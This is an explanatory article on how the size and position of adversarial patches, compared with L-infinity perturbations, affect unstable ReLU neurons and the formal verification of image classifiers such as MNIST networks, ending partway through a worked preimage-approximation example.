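# Adversarial patches and L-infinity perturbations: how patch size and position affect a neural network

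## How does a patch differ from a small change to every pixel?

An adversarial patch is a small region of an image that an attacker fills with chosen pixel values to make a neural network misclassify the whole image. An L-infinity perturbation has the same aim but can change every pixel, each by no more than a fixed amount ε. Both are standard models of attack in research on the reliability of image classifiers. A larger patch lets the attacker change more pixels, so size clearly matters. The effect of position is less obvious. After experiments on a small classifier of handwritten digits, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) hypothesised in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* that pixels near the centre of an image influence a network's output more than others do. Testing this hypothesis requires being clear about what each kind of attack allows and what counts as influence.

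### Images, classifiers and adversarial examples

A computer represents a grey image as a list of numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 1 for white. Images in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits long used for testing, are 28 × 28 pixels, so each is a list (a vector) of 784 numbers. A colour image needs three numbers per pixel, so a 32 × 32 image has 3,072. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per number, and a set of images forms a shape in that space.

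An image classifier is a function that takes such a vector and returns one score for each class, such as each of the ten digits. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A neural network computes these scores through layers of simple units called neurons. Each neuron adds a constant to a weighted sum of its inputs to get its pre-activation, then applies an activation function to the result. The networks in this line of work mostly use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which is max(z, 0). A pre-activation of 2 stays 2, and a pre-activation of −2 becomes 0. Without the bend at zero, each score would be just a weighted sum of the network's inputs plus a constant, however many layers it had. The bend lets the network represent more complicated functions, but it also makes the network hard to reason about.

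*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) defines an adversarial example as an image x′ that is close to an original image x by some measure of distance but is given a different, wrong class. A person would still classify x′ correctly. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack aims for a particular one. The definition depends mostly on what "close" means, and L-infinity perturbations and patches are two ways of making that precise.

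With either a patch or a small change to every pixel, the attacker can turn one original into many different images, which together form the perturbation region. Verification means proving that no image in this region changes the prediction. In *Robustness Verification against Adversarial Patch Attacks via Group-Lasso Semidefinite Relaxation*, Nakagawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2026) write this as the condition that, for every image x in the region, the highest-scoring class is correct and the same as for the original image.

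### Two boxes of different shape

Both perturbation regions are boxes, in the sense that each pixel ranges over an interval of its own, independently of all the others.

An L-infinity perturbation can set pixel i to any value from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε). With ε = 0.07, a mid-grey pixel at 0.50 can range from 0.43 to 0.57, and a black pixel from 0 to 0.07. The box extends along all 784 dimensions, but by at most 0.14 in each.

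For a patch of k × k pixels at a fixed position, each of the k² pixels inside can take any value from 0 to 1, while every other pixel keeps its original value. The possible images for a 4 × 4 patch on an MNIST digit therefore form a box with sixteen sides of length 1 and no extent in the remaining 768 dimensions. On a colour image, the number of full-length sides is 3k². *PatchGuard++* (2021) gives the formula x′ = (1 − p) ⊙ x + p ⊙ x″ for the same set, where p is a mask with ones inside the patch and zeros outside, x″ holds the content of the patch, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel.

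Neither box contains the other. With ε = 0.1, a patch attacker can turn a black pixel white, a change of 1, which is ten times the L-infinity limit. An L-infinity attacker can lighten the entire black background of a digit by 0.05, which a patch attacker can't do because it changes pixels outside the patch. The first example works for any ε below 1 as long as the patch covers a fully black or fully white pixel, and on MNIST it nearly always does. (A mid-grey pixel can change by only 0.5 in either direction, so for an entirely mid-grey image, the L-infinity box would contain every patch box from ε = 0.5 upwards.) At ε = 1 the L-infinity limit no longer restricts anything, as *Detecting Patch Adversarial Attacks with Image Residuals* (2020) points out, so the L-infinity box contains every patch box. The values used in practice are far smaller. For example, *PREMAP* (2024), the journal version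 of the Oxford work, uses values between 0.026 and 0.09 in its MNIST experiments.

A proof for one region therefore doesn't cover images that lie only in the other. A network might withstand both threats, but this has to be shown for each one separately. Experiments suggest that the difference matters in practice. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, trained networks to withstand L-infinity perturbations and then attacked them with simulated physical objects. Against stickers on stop signs, the best of these networks classified fewer than half of the signs correctly once the attack was strong, though the test used only 40 images, so the exact percentages deserve little weight. Against patterned eyeglass frames that covered 6.5% of the pixels of a face, accuracy fell below 40%. The networks held up much better against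 the L-infinity attacks they had trained on, and Wu and colleagues concluded that the mismatch between the two threats was the more likely cause of the failures.

So far the patch has had a fixed position. A k × k patch fits in a 28 × 28 image in (28 − k + 1)² positions, which is 676 for k = 3, 625 for k = 4 and 484 for k = 7. If the attacker can choose the position, the perturbation region for a 4 × 4 patch is the union of 625 boxes, which is not itself a box. The smallest box containing it is the entire cube of possible images, because every pixel lies under the patch in at least one position. That cube includes clean pictures of every other digit, so no useful guarantee can hold over it, and proofs that cover all positions need different methods.

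The attacker would have far more choices if the pixels did not have to touch. *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a patch attack as a special case of a sparse attack. In a sparse attack, the attacker picks a limited number of pixels anywhere in the image and changes them by any amount. There are about 8 × 10³² ways to pick 16 pixels out of 784.

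### Volume cannot rank the two threats

Volume is a poor way to compare the sizes of the two regions, because in high dimensions it is very sensitive to ε. The volume of a box is the product of its sides. Raising ε from 0.06 to 0.07, a change no viewer would notice, lengthens a typical side from 0.12 to 0.14, a factor of 7/6. Black and white pixels can move in only one direction, so their sides are half as long, but they grow by the same factor. Over 784 pixels, the volume grows by a factor of (7/6)⁷⁸⁴, or about 3 × 10⁵².

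The patch box has a volume of 1 in its own dimensions, whether the patch is 3 × 3 or 7 × 7, because every side has length 1. In the full 784-dimensional space its volume is zero, just as a sheet of paper with no thickness has no volume in a room. By this measure, any L-infinity region, however small its ε, is infinitely larger than the box of any patch that leaves at least one pixel unchanged, and all such patch boxes are the same size.

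Other measures of size disagree about which attack is larger. If one adds up the changes to all pixels, an L-infinity perturbation with ε = 0.07 can reach about 55 (784 × 0.07) and a 4 × 4 patch at most 16, which makes the patch look milder. In straight-line distance from the original image, the L-infinity perturbation can reach at most 1.96 and the patch can reach 4, which makes the patch look more severe. There seems to be no neutral scale for matching a patch size to an ε, so any comparison has to be based on what the network does with the images. The fraction of a given box that the network classifies correctly is still meaningful, because it is a number between 0 and 1 for either kind of attack.

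### Why patches matter physically

Levine and Feizi observe that an attacker needs direct access to the numbers that enter the network to shift every pixel by a few hundredths. Without that access, the attacker would have to alter everything in the camera's view. Eykholt and colleagues add that a camera may not register such faint changes, that the attacker cannot control the background behind a road sign, which varies with the viewing angle, and that printers reproduce colours imperfectly.

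Their own attack changed only the surface of the object. They put black and white stickers, shaped to look like graffiti, on a real stop sign. The classifier assigned the sign to the class they had chosen in every laboratory photograph and in 84.8% of the video frames from a moving car. They also noticed that the placement of the stickers affected the result. They attributed this to objects having strong and weak features for the classifier, and they searched the surface of the sign for the weak ones before fixing the final layout. This early observation concerns position on the sign, not position in the image, though the two are easy to confuse when the sign fills the middle of the picture.

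Attackers can alter a sign's appearance with light instead of a sticker. *Secure Traffic Sign Recognition* (Cao, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) describes attacks that use infrared spots, laser lines, artificial shadows and projected images. Road crews can spot and remove a sticker, whereas an attacker can switch off a lamp. Similar changes can occur without malicious intent. *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification* (Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2025) uses real graffiti and a sunbeam across a sign as motivating examples, and shows how to represent the sunbeam as a perturbation region. Sunlight only adds brightness, so each pixel inside a jagged triangle may range from its original value up to white, while the rest of the image stays fixed. This region is still a box, but the pixels that vary form an irregular shape and their intervals extend in only one direction.

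A square patch is an idealised model of physical attacks. The attacker can set the pixels inside the square more freely than any printer or lamp would allow, so a proof that the network withstands every possible patch in that square also covers every sticker that fits inside it. The proof does not cover several stickers spread over a sign, or a photograph in which the lighting or angle has also changed.

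The seriousness of the physical threat depends on the system under attack. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and Pesé, 2026) tested four ordinary networks on German traffic signs. Accuracy was between 96% and 99.5% on clean images, between 50% and 67% with adversarial printed patches, and between 57% and 71% with adversarial shadows, even though the attacks were computed against a different network. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), a large measurement study of commercial systems, found that published attacks succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions but much less often than expected overall. One likely factor is spatial memorization, a design common in commercial products that lies outside the classifier. Figures for a classifier alone therefore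 do not give failure rates on the road.

### Three meanings of sensitivity

The claim that a network is more sensitive to a central patch than to a corner patch could refer to any of three measurements, which can give conflicting results.

One measure of a patch's effect is the share of random fillings that change the prediction. The experimenter fixes the patch's size and position, draws each pixel value inside it at random between 0 and 1, runs the network, and repeats. This estimates the proportion of all possible fillings that the network gets wrong. In Zhang and colleagues' formal version of this idea, a network satisfies a quantitative property if it assigns the right class to at least a proportion p of the input region. The share of fillings that change the prediction is usually small. Björklund and colleagues note that most perturbations not designed to be adversarial leave the predicted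 class unchanged.

Another question is whether any filling changes the prediction. This is the worst case, which verification addresses. Such a filling can exist even when only a tiny share of fillings change the prediction. For example, a 4 × 4 patch might fool the network only if each of its sixteen pixels falls in one particular half of its range. A random filling does that once in 65,536 attempts on average, so an experimenter who draws 2,000 of them will most likely see no error, while an attacker who can follow the network's gradients may find one quickly. A successful attack proves that a bad filling exists, but a failed attack doesn't rule one out, because a better attack might have succeeded.

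One of the two questions can also be harder to answer than the other. In one test in *PREMAP*, on an MNIST image with ε = 0.04, the award-winning verifier α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds. The *PREMAP* algorithm took three seconds to construct a set of images with guaranteed correct predictions that filled an estimated 100% of the region. That estimate comes from sampling, so the region could still contain a very small set of misclassified images that the samples missed.

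The remaining measurement is the number of unstable neurons, which are ReLU neurons whose computed bounds over the region lie on both sides of zero. It reflects how hard the network is to analyse more than what mistakes it makes. If there are no unstable neurons, the network is a linear function on the region and a verifier can compute the worst filling exactly, though that filling may still change the prediction. If there are many, the verifier has to use loose bounds and may fail to prove that a network is safe even when no patch can fool it. The hypothesis about central pixels arose because Zhang and colleagues found that their algorithm had difficulty with patches at the centre and suspected that there were more unstable neurons there.

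## What is an unstable neuron, and how do patch size and position change the number?

A verifier finds which ReLU neurons are unstable over a perturbation region by computing a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each neuron's pre-activation z. Every image in the region gives a z between l and u, though the true range may be narrower. If l ≥ 0, the neuron is active, and ReLU passes z on unchanged for every image. If u ≤ 0, the neuron is inactive, and its output is always 0. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning the bounds allow it to be active for some images and inactive for others.

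Active and inactive neurons are both stable, and a verifier can replace them with z and 0 respectively without error. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) starts from a stricter definition, under which a neuron is unstable only if two images in the region give pre-activations of opposite sign. Checking that directly would mean considering every image in the region, so the paper also uses computed bounds. The number of unstable neurons therefore depends on the network, the region and the method used to compute the bounds.

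### Replacing a neuron with straight lines

The output of an unstable neuron has a bend at z = 0, and the bend is what makes exact calculation expensive. A linear relaxation gets rid of it by enclosing the output between two straight lines. If a is the neuron's output after ReLU, the formulas in *PREMAP* are:

- active neuron: a = z
- inactive neuron: a = 0
- unstable neuron: αz ≤ a ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any α from 0 to 1

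The upper line for an unstable neuron runs from (l, 0) to (u, u), so it touches the true function at both ends and lies above it in between. The lower line passes through the origin, and the verifier may pick whichever slope α gives the best final result. The upper line and the lower lines for α = 0 and α = 1 form a triangle, the tightest convex shape around one ReLU.

The error is largest at z = 0, where the true output is 0 but the upper line is at −ul/(u − l). For bounds of −1 and 1, the error is 0.5. For bounds of −0.42 and 0.02, it is only 0.019, although the neuron counts as unstable in both cases. Stable neurons pass linear bounds on without loss, so only unstable neurons add error, as described in *TorchLean* (2026), a framework for machine-checked reasoning about neural networks.

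### Up to 2^U cases

To get an exact answer, a verifier can consider each unstable neuron both as active and as inactive. Once every unstable neuron has a fixed state, the network is a linear function on the corresponding part of the region, and the worst image there is easy to find. With U unstable neurons, there are up to 2^U combinations of states. *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) gives this as the worst case for any exact method that distinguishes the states. Each neuron that becomes stable halves the maximum number of combinations, which is 1,024 for ten unstable neurons and about 1.3 × 10³⁰ for a hundred.

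Many exact verifiers write the problem as a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables may only be 0 or 1. The usual encoding gives every unstable neuron one such binary variable. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026) showed that half of these variables suffice in the last hidden layer, because ReLU is a convex function. When the verifier minimises a score, the minimisation already puts last-layer neurons with positive weights on the true ReLU curve, so only those with negative weights need a binary variable. With ten positive and ten negative weights, the maximum number of combinations of binary values falls from 2²⁰, about a million, to 2¹⁰. *SART* also proved that, if P ≠ NP, no such saving is possible in the earlier layers. Its verifier gets around this by treating each layer in turn as if it were the last one.

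For small patches, 2^U can also overestimate the number of cases that occur. Each first-layer neuron switches state along a flat boundary in image space, and a k × k patch on a greyscale image spans only k² dimensions of that space. By a standard result in geometry, U flat boundaries can cut a d-dimensional space into no more pieces than the sum of the binomial coefficients C(U, 0) to C(U, d). For a 3 × 3 patch and 100 unstable first-layer neurons, this sum is about 2 × 10¹², which is still enormous but far below 2¹⁰⁰. This limit doesn't directly apply to deeper layers, because the boundaries there are no longer flat.

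In practice, verifiers avoid checking most cases by using branch and bound. They split one neuron at a time into its two states, recompute the bounds, and drop a branch as soon as the bounds prove it safe. A larger network can be easier to verify this way than a smaller one. *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (Liao, Genest and colleagues, 2025) compares an MNIST network with 500 ReLU neurons to a network with 107,496 that was trained to be easy to verify. With a limit of 2,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN left about 50% of the images undecided on the small network and none on the large one. However, training for easy verification left the large network with an accuracy of only 29% on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. Xiao and colleagues similarly argue that a hypothetical network with 1,000 ReLU neurons, of which 100 are unstable, will probably be easier to verify than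 one with 200 that are all unstable.

### The half-width rule

The same calculation gives the exact bounds on a first-layer neuron for both L-infinity perturbations and patches, because both perturbation regions are boxes. Each pixel i ranges over an interval with midpoint cᵢ and half-width rᵢ. The neuron's pre-activation is w·x + b, where x is the input, w is the neuron's weight vector and b is its bias, so at the centre of the box it equals w·c + b.

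To raise the pre-activation as far as possible, an attacker moves each pixel with a positive weight to the top of its interval and each pixel with a negative weight to the bottom. Pixel i then contributes an increase of |wᵢ|rᵢ. The pixels move independently, so the attacker can make all of these changes at once. Lowering the pre-activation works the same way in reverse. The possible values are exactly those from

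w·c + b − Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ to w·c + b + Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ,

a result that Zhou and colleagues prove for boxes with a different half-width in each dimension. Zero lies strictly inside this range, and the neuron is unstable, when

|w·c + b| < Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ.

An L-infinity perturbation gives a mid-grey pixel the midpoint xᵢ and the half-width ε. Allowing for the limits at black and white, the general formulas are

cᵢ = [min(1, xᵢ + ε) + max(0, xᵢ − ε)]/2 and rᵢ = [min(1, xᵢ + ε) − max(0, xᵢ − ε)]/2.

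A black pixel therefore has midpoint ε/2 and half-width ε/2, and a white pixel has midpoint 1 − ε/2 and the same half-width.

Each pixel inside a patch has midpoint ½ and half-width ½, and each pixel outside has midpoint xᵢ and half-width 0. The sum Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ is then half the neuron's total absolute weight on the pixels under the patch. The patch's position determines which weights enter this sum, and its size determines how many. If one patch contains another, every first-layer neuron that is unstable for the smaller patch is also unstable for the larger, because the larger patch allows every image the smaller one does. This is not guaranteed for patches in different places.

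The attacker can overwrite the pixels under the patch, so their original brightness doesn't affect a neuron's pre-activation range. Two images that differ only in those pixels have the same perturbation region and therefore the same unstable neurons. Only the pixels outside the patch affect how far the image places the pre-activation from zero at the centre of the box.

Suppose a neuron gives all 784 pixels of an MNIST image weights of the same absolute size m, and every pixel is black or white. An L-infinity perturbation with ε = 0.07 then gives Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ = 784 × 0.035m, or about 27.4m. A 4 × 4 patch gives 8m, and a 7 × 7 patch gives 24.5m. With equal weights, moving a patch could change the neuron's value at the centre of the box but not the width of its range.

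Many image classifiers begin with a convolutional layer, in which each neuron takes input from only a small window of the image. Xiao and colleagues note that such a layer is equivalent to an ordinary one with weights of zero outside the window, so the same rule applies. A neuron whose window does not touch the patch has a half-width sum of zero and cannot be unstable. This alone can let a central patch influence more neurons than a corner patch. If the windows are 5 × 5 pixels and shift by one pixel at a time, a 4 × 4 patch near the middle touches 8 × 8 = 64 window positions. The same patch in a corner touches only 4 × 4 = 16 if the network adds no border of blank pixels, or 36 with a two-pixel border. These figures count the neurons that the patch can influence, not all of which will be unstable.

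### A worked example

Consider an "image" of five pixels in a row with the values (0, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0), a bright stroke on a dark background. Three first-layer neurons look at it:

- Neuron A has weights (0.1, 0.5, 1, 0.5, 0.1) and constant −0.8. Its pre-activation on the original image is 0.70.
- Neuron B has weights (0.1, −0.6, 1, −0.6, 0.1) and constant −0.15. Its pre-activation is 0.25.
- Neuron C has weights (0.1, 0.3, −0.8, 0.3, 0.1) and constant 0.2. Its pre-activation is −0.30.

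For neuron B and an L-infinity perturbation with ε = 0.2, the box is centred at (0.1, 0.5, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1) and has half-widths (0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2, 0.1). The pre-activation at the centre is 0.17, and Σ|wᵢ|rᵢ is 0.36. The pre-activation therefore ranges from −0.19 to 0.53, so the neuron is unstable. The other entries in the table come from the same calculation.

| Perturbation | Neuron A | Neuron B | Neuron C | Unstable neurons |
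|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, ε = 0.1 | 0.50 to 0.82 | 0.03 to 0.39 | −0.36 to −0.14 | 0 |
| L-infinity, ε = 0.2 | 0.30 to 0.94 | −0.19 to 0.53 (unstable) | −0.42 to 0.02 (unstable) | 2 |
| One-pixel patch at the left edge | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.25 to 0.35 | −0.30 to −0.20 | 0 |
| Two-pixel patch at the left edge | 0.45 to 1.05 | −0.05 to 0.65 (unstable) | −0.45 to −0.05 | 1 |
| One-pixel patch at the centre | −0.30 to 0.70 (unstable) | −0.75 to 0.25 (unstable) | −0.30 to 0.50 (unstable) | 3 |

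Widening the patch at the left edge from one pixel to two makes neuron B unstable, because the second pixel's weight in that neuron is −0.6. A one-pixel patch at the centre, though smaller, makes all three neurons unstable. An L-infinity perturbation would need an ε above 0.35 to make all three unstable, because neuron A stays active up to that value.

Three unstable neurons allow eight combinations of on and off states, but only four occur with the central patch. As the attacker raises the central pixel from 0 to 1, neuron A switches on at 0.3, neuron C switches off at 0.625, and neuron B switches on at 0.75. These three switches divide the interval into four pieces, one for each combination that occurs.

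The central pixel has so much influence in this example because all three neurons give it their largest weight. Neurons with large weights at the edge would reverse the result. The half-width rule explains how a central patch could cause more instability, but only measurements, such as Zhang and colleagues' on MNIST, can show whether trained networks have larger weights at the center.

### How bounds widen in later layers

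The simplest way to continue past the first layer is interval bound propagation. The verifier applies ReLU to both ends of each neuron's range, treats the resulting intervals as a new box, and uses the half-width rule again for the next layer. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) writes it, this rule turns a box with centre μ and half-widths r into one with centre Wμ + b and half-widths |W|r, where W is the layer's table of weights and |W| is the same table without minus signs. Because the signs are dropped, the half-widths always add up, even when positive and negative effects cancel in an actual image.

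Tsay (2026), in *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models*, derives the same rule for the full width of each range and concludes that widths compound multiplicatively with depth. ReLU partly limits this growth. It preserves the width of an active neuron's interval, removes the negative part of an unstable neuron's interval, and reduces an inactive neuron's interval to 0. A patch that leaves most first-layer neurons inactive therefore passes on little uncertainty, while one that makes many of them unstable passes wide intervals to later layers.

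Interval bounds also don't account for neurons in the same layer depending on the same pixels. Under the central patch of the worked example, neuron A's output ranges from 0 to 0.7 and neuron C's from 0 to 0.5. Suppose a second-layer neuron adds these outputs and subtracts 0.8. Interval bounds put its pre-activation between −0.8 and 0.4, so it counts as unstable. But neuron A's output is highest when the central pixel is white, while neuron C's is highest when that pixel is black. Over all values of the pixel, the sum of the two outputs never exceeds 0.7, so the true pre-activation lies between −0.54 and −0.1 and the neuron is always inactive.

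The linear relaxation correctly proves that the second-layer neuron is inactive in this case. Let t be the value of the central pixel. Neuron A has pre-activation t − 0.3 with bounds −0.3 and 0.7, and its upper line is 0.7t. Neuron C has pre-activation 0.5 − 0.8t with bounds −0.3 and 0.5, and its upper line is 0.5 − 0.5t. The sum of the two lines is 0.5 + 0.2t, which is at most 0.7. The second-layer neuron's pre-activation is therefore at most 0.7 − 0.8 = −0.1.

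Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN do this systematically by working backwards from the neuron. They write its pre-activation as a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs. For an upper bound, they replace each output whose weight is positive with its upper line and each output whose weight is negative with its lower line. They repeat this layer by layer until only pixels remain. The result is a linear function of the image, and the half-width rule gives its largest value over the box. The rule therefore applies in every layer, with the coefficients from the backward pass in place of the neuron's own weights. For a patch, again only the coefficients of the pixels it covers affect the width.

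The method used to bound a network can greatly change the count of unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues compared three methods on an MNIST network under L-infinity perturbations with ε = 0.1. In the first layer, all three gave an average of 61.14 unstable neurons, because the half-width rule is exact there. In the second layer, interval bounds gave 188.44, compared with 185.30 for the bounds of an exact verifier. In the third, they gave 69.96 compared with 31.73, an excess of 120.5%. An improved interval method that lets the effects of active neurons cancel reduced the third-layer excess to 36.8%. When a study reports more unstable neurons for one patch than for another, part of the difference in the deeper layers could therefore come from looser bounds. The comparison is only fair if both counts come from the same method, and even then the bounds may loosen faster for one patch than for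 the other.

### The share of the gradient under the patch

The half-width rule also shows when a patch has more influence than an L-infinity perturbation. If a score is a linear function of the pixels with gradient g, then gᵢ is the change in the score per unit change in pixel i. For a first-layer neuron, the gradient is its weights.

An L-infinity attacker can change each pixel by ε and so move the score by at most ε times the sum of all |gᵢ|, a bound that Xiao and colleagues use to explain why training against such attacks favours small weights. A patch attacker can change each covered pixel by up to 1 and so move the score by at most the sum of |gᵢ| over the patch. Setting aside the limits at black and white, the patch moves the score further when

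(sum of |gᵢ| under the patch)/(sum of |gᵢ| over the whole image) > ε.

In words, the patch has to hold more than a fraction ε of the gradient's total absolute value.

Pixel values can't go past black or white, which changes the threshold slightly. Under a patch, the width of the range of possible scores equals the sum of |gᵢ| over the covered pixels. Under an L-infinity perturbation with ε up to 0.5, each pixel's interval is between ε and 2ε wide, depending on how close it is to black or white. The share of absolute weight a patch must cover to match the L-infinity range is therefore between ε and 2ε. It is ε for an image with only black and white pixels, which is nearly true of MNIST, and 2ε if every pixel is at least ε away from both black and white. In the worked example, the two-pixel patch at the left edge covers 27% of neuron A's absolute weight. With ε = 0.2, this is between 20% and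 40%, and the L-infinity range is slightly wider than the patch range, at 0.64 against 0.60.

On a 28 × 28 image, a 4 × 4 patch covers 2.0% of the pixels and a 7 × 7 patch covers 6.25%. If the gradient were spread evenly, the patches would match L-infinity perturbations with ε of about 0.02 and 0.06. For a 4 × 4 patch to match ε = 0.07, the pixels under it must average 3.4 times the gradient of a typical pixel. For a 7 × 7 patch, the figure is only 1.12 times. Whether the smaller patch matches ε = 0.07 therefore depends heavily on its position, while the larger one comes close almost anywhere the gradient isn't unusually weak.

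This comparison is exact for first-layer neurons, and for a whole network only if it has no unstable neurons over the regions in question. Otherwise it is an approximation, because the gradient changes from one image to another within the region. The approximation is probably worse for patches, because changing a pixel by up to 1 takes the image much further from the original than changing it by 0.07. The gradient on the clean image may be small for a group of pixels that would matter a great deal once an attacker changed them.

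### Unstable neurons with little effect

Each unstable neuron adds one to the count, though some have almost no effect on the prediction. In the worked example, neuron C is unstable for ε = 0.2, but its output can reach only 0.02, compared with 0.5 under the central patch. Unless later layers multiply the 0.02 by a large weight, whether the neuron is on or off makes no practical difference.

A neuron can also have a wide range without affecting the bound a verifier needs. Liao and colleagues score each unstable neuron by estimating how much the bound on one chosen output would improve if the verifier treated that neuron exactly instead of relaxing it. They prove that treating a neuron with a score of zero exactly cannot improve the bound. This happens, for example, when the optimisation already puts the relaxed neuron on the true ReLU curve, the same effect that reduces the number of binary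 variables needed in the last layer.

Experiments by Liao and colleagues suggest that relatively few neurons account for most of the difficulty. For one CIFAR-10 image and a network with 16,634 ReLU neurons, they treated up to 60 neurons exactly and relaxed the rest. This gave better bounds than treating every unstable neuron exactly within any time limit they considered reasonable, and was more than ten times as fast. The choice of neurons mattered. An older rule, which ranks neurons by the width of their range times the size of their outgoing weight, needed 24 neurons to reach the accuracy that Liao and colleagues reached with four.

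So a central patch with twice as many unstable neurons as a corner patch isn't necessarily twice as dangerous, or even much harder to verify, because the extra neurons might hardly affect the scores.

### Training networks to have fewer unstable neurons

Networks trained for the same task can have different numbers of unstable neurons. Xiao and colleagues reduced the number by adding a penalty to the training objective, −tanh(1 + ul), which is low when a neuron's two bounds have the same sign and high when they lie far apart on either side of zero. For an MNIST network and ε = 0.1, the average count fell from 290.5 to 105.4, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 98.94% to 98.68%. The average time to solve a verification problem fell from 6.43 to 0.49 seconds. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, the count fell from 665.9 to 54.2, but accuracy fell much more, from 50.69% to 40.45%, which suggests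 that the network had been using many of those neurons to tell the classes apart.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, use a penalty that does not need bounds during training. For each training image, they search for a nearby image that changes the pattern of neuron activity as much as possible, and then penalise the difference in activity. They compared their method with the penalty of Xiao and colleagues on several networks. The table gives the results for their largest MNIST network, which has about 1.9 million parameters. They trained it with ε = 0.3 and verified it at three values of ε, with a limit of 120 seconds per image.

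| ε at verification | Stable neurons, sign penalty | Stable neurons, consistency training | Images verified, sign penalty | Images verified, consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 48.4% | 92.1% | 86.0% | 96.6% |
| 0.2 | 4.3% | 68.7% | 1.5% | 46.3% |
| 0.3 | 0.0% | 52.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two networks had similar accuracy on clean images, 99.3% with the sign penalty and 99.0% with consistency training, but their stability differed greatly at every ε. At ε = 0.3, the verifier proved no images safe, even though more than half of the neurons were stable. Both networks resisted a strong attack on about 92% of the images at that ε, so actual errors can explain only a small part of the failure. The unstable neurons were evidently enough to make the verifier run out of time.

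More recent methods differ in what they penalise. *Lipschitz-aware Linearity Grafting for Certified Robustness* (2025) pushes the slope of the relaxation's upper line, u/(u − l), away from ½ towards 0 or 1, the slopes of an inactive and an active neuron. Tsay penalises the width of the bounds or their distance from stability. In his tests with small networks that approximate mathematical functions, the number of unstable neurons in a network with three hidden layers of 25 neurons fell from all 75 to between 32 and 43. Another of his penalties targets the error of the relaxation at the training points. It almost eliminated that error but left the number of unstable neurons as high as before, and the solver still had to branch on them. The number of unstable neurons and the looseness of the relaxation are related, but a training method can reduce one without reducing the other.

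The image classifiers in these experiments were trained for stability under L-infinity perturbations, and there is little reason to expect the gains to carry over fully to patches. In the worked example, all three neurons are stable for ε = 0.1, but all three are unstable when an attacker controls only the central pixel. Training against L-infinity perturbations reduces the total absolute weight, but the remaining weight can still be concentrated in a few places, where a patch could exploit it. Xiao and colleagues say their method also works for other sets of perturbations, so one could compute the penalty over patch boxes instead. To help against a patch whose position is unknown, a neuron would ideally remain stable for all positions at once. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) measures this kind of joint stability for changes to randomly chosen pixels.

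## What did the first comparison of central and corner patches find?

The first comparison of central and corner patches was a by-product of another experiment. In *On Preimage Approximation for Neural Networks*, the full version of the paper that proposed the hypothesis about central pixels, Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023) tested how large a perturbation region their new algorithm could handle. They tried L-infinity perturbations of several strengths, and patches of several sizes at the centre and in the corner of an MNIST image. The algorithm could handle much larger patches in the corner than at the centre. Whether this difference comes from the network or the algorithm depends on how the algorithm works.

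### Approximating a preimage

The preimage is the part of the perturbation region that the network assigns to a given class, here the correct one. Verification only checks whether the preimage fills the whole region. Preimage approximation estimates the preimage, which is still useful when some images in the region fool the network.

An exact description requires a separate case for every combination of neuron states that occurs, so computing one is slow even for small networks. *PREMAP* reports tests on small networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with a hidden layer of 21 neurons. An exact method took 6,363 seconds on average, while the approximate algorithm took about 11 seconds to cover 91% of the preimage.

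The algorithm builds an under-approximation, a set of images that the network provably classifies correctly, and enlarges it step by step:

1. It draws random images from the perturbation region and runs the network on them. The share with the correct class gives an estimate of the preimage's volume. Zhang and colleagues used 10,000 samples.
2. For each of the nine wrong digits, it takes the correct digit's score minus the wrong digit's score and finds a linear function of the pixels that never exceeds this margin. The linear relaxation of the unstable neurons supplies the function.
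3. Wherever all nine linear functions are at least zero, the prediction must be correct. Each function cuts the region along a flat boundary, so the images that meet all nine conditions form a polytope, a shape with flat faces.
4. It adjusts the free slopes α of the relaxation to make the polytope as large as possible.
5. If the coverage ratio is below the target, 0.75 in the MNIST experiments, it splits the region at an unstable neuron into a part where the neuron is active and a part where it is inactive. In each part it replaces the neuron's relaxation with the exact line and computes a new polytope.
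6. It picks the part with the largest volume of correctly classified images still outside the polytopes, splits that part again, and continues until it reaches the target or an iteration limit.

At each split, the algorithm chooses the unstable neuron that divides the random samples most evenly. Robustness verifiers usually split on the neuron that most improves the bound at the worst image, but a preimage approximation has to gain volume across the whole region.

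The algorithm uses random samples to guide the search and estimate volumes. It uses only the linear bounds to prove that images inside a polytope have the correct class, so an unlucky sample cannot invalidate the proof. A user can stop the algorithm at any point and keep the polytopes it has found so far.

The five-pixel image from the previous section illustrates the procedure. The attacker controls the central pixel, whose value is t. Suppose the correct class's margin over its only rival is A − C + 0.2, where A and C are the outputs of neurons A and C. The true margin is at least zero when t ≥ 1/3, so the preimage fills two thirds of the region.

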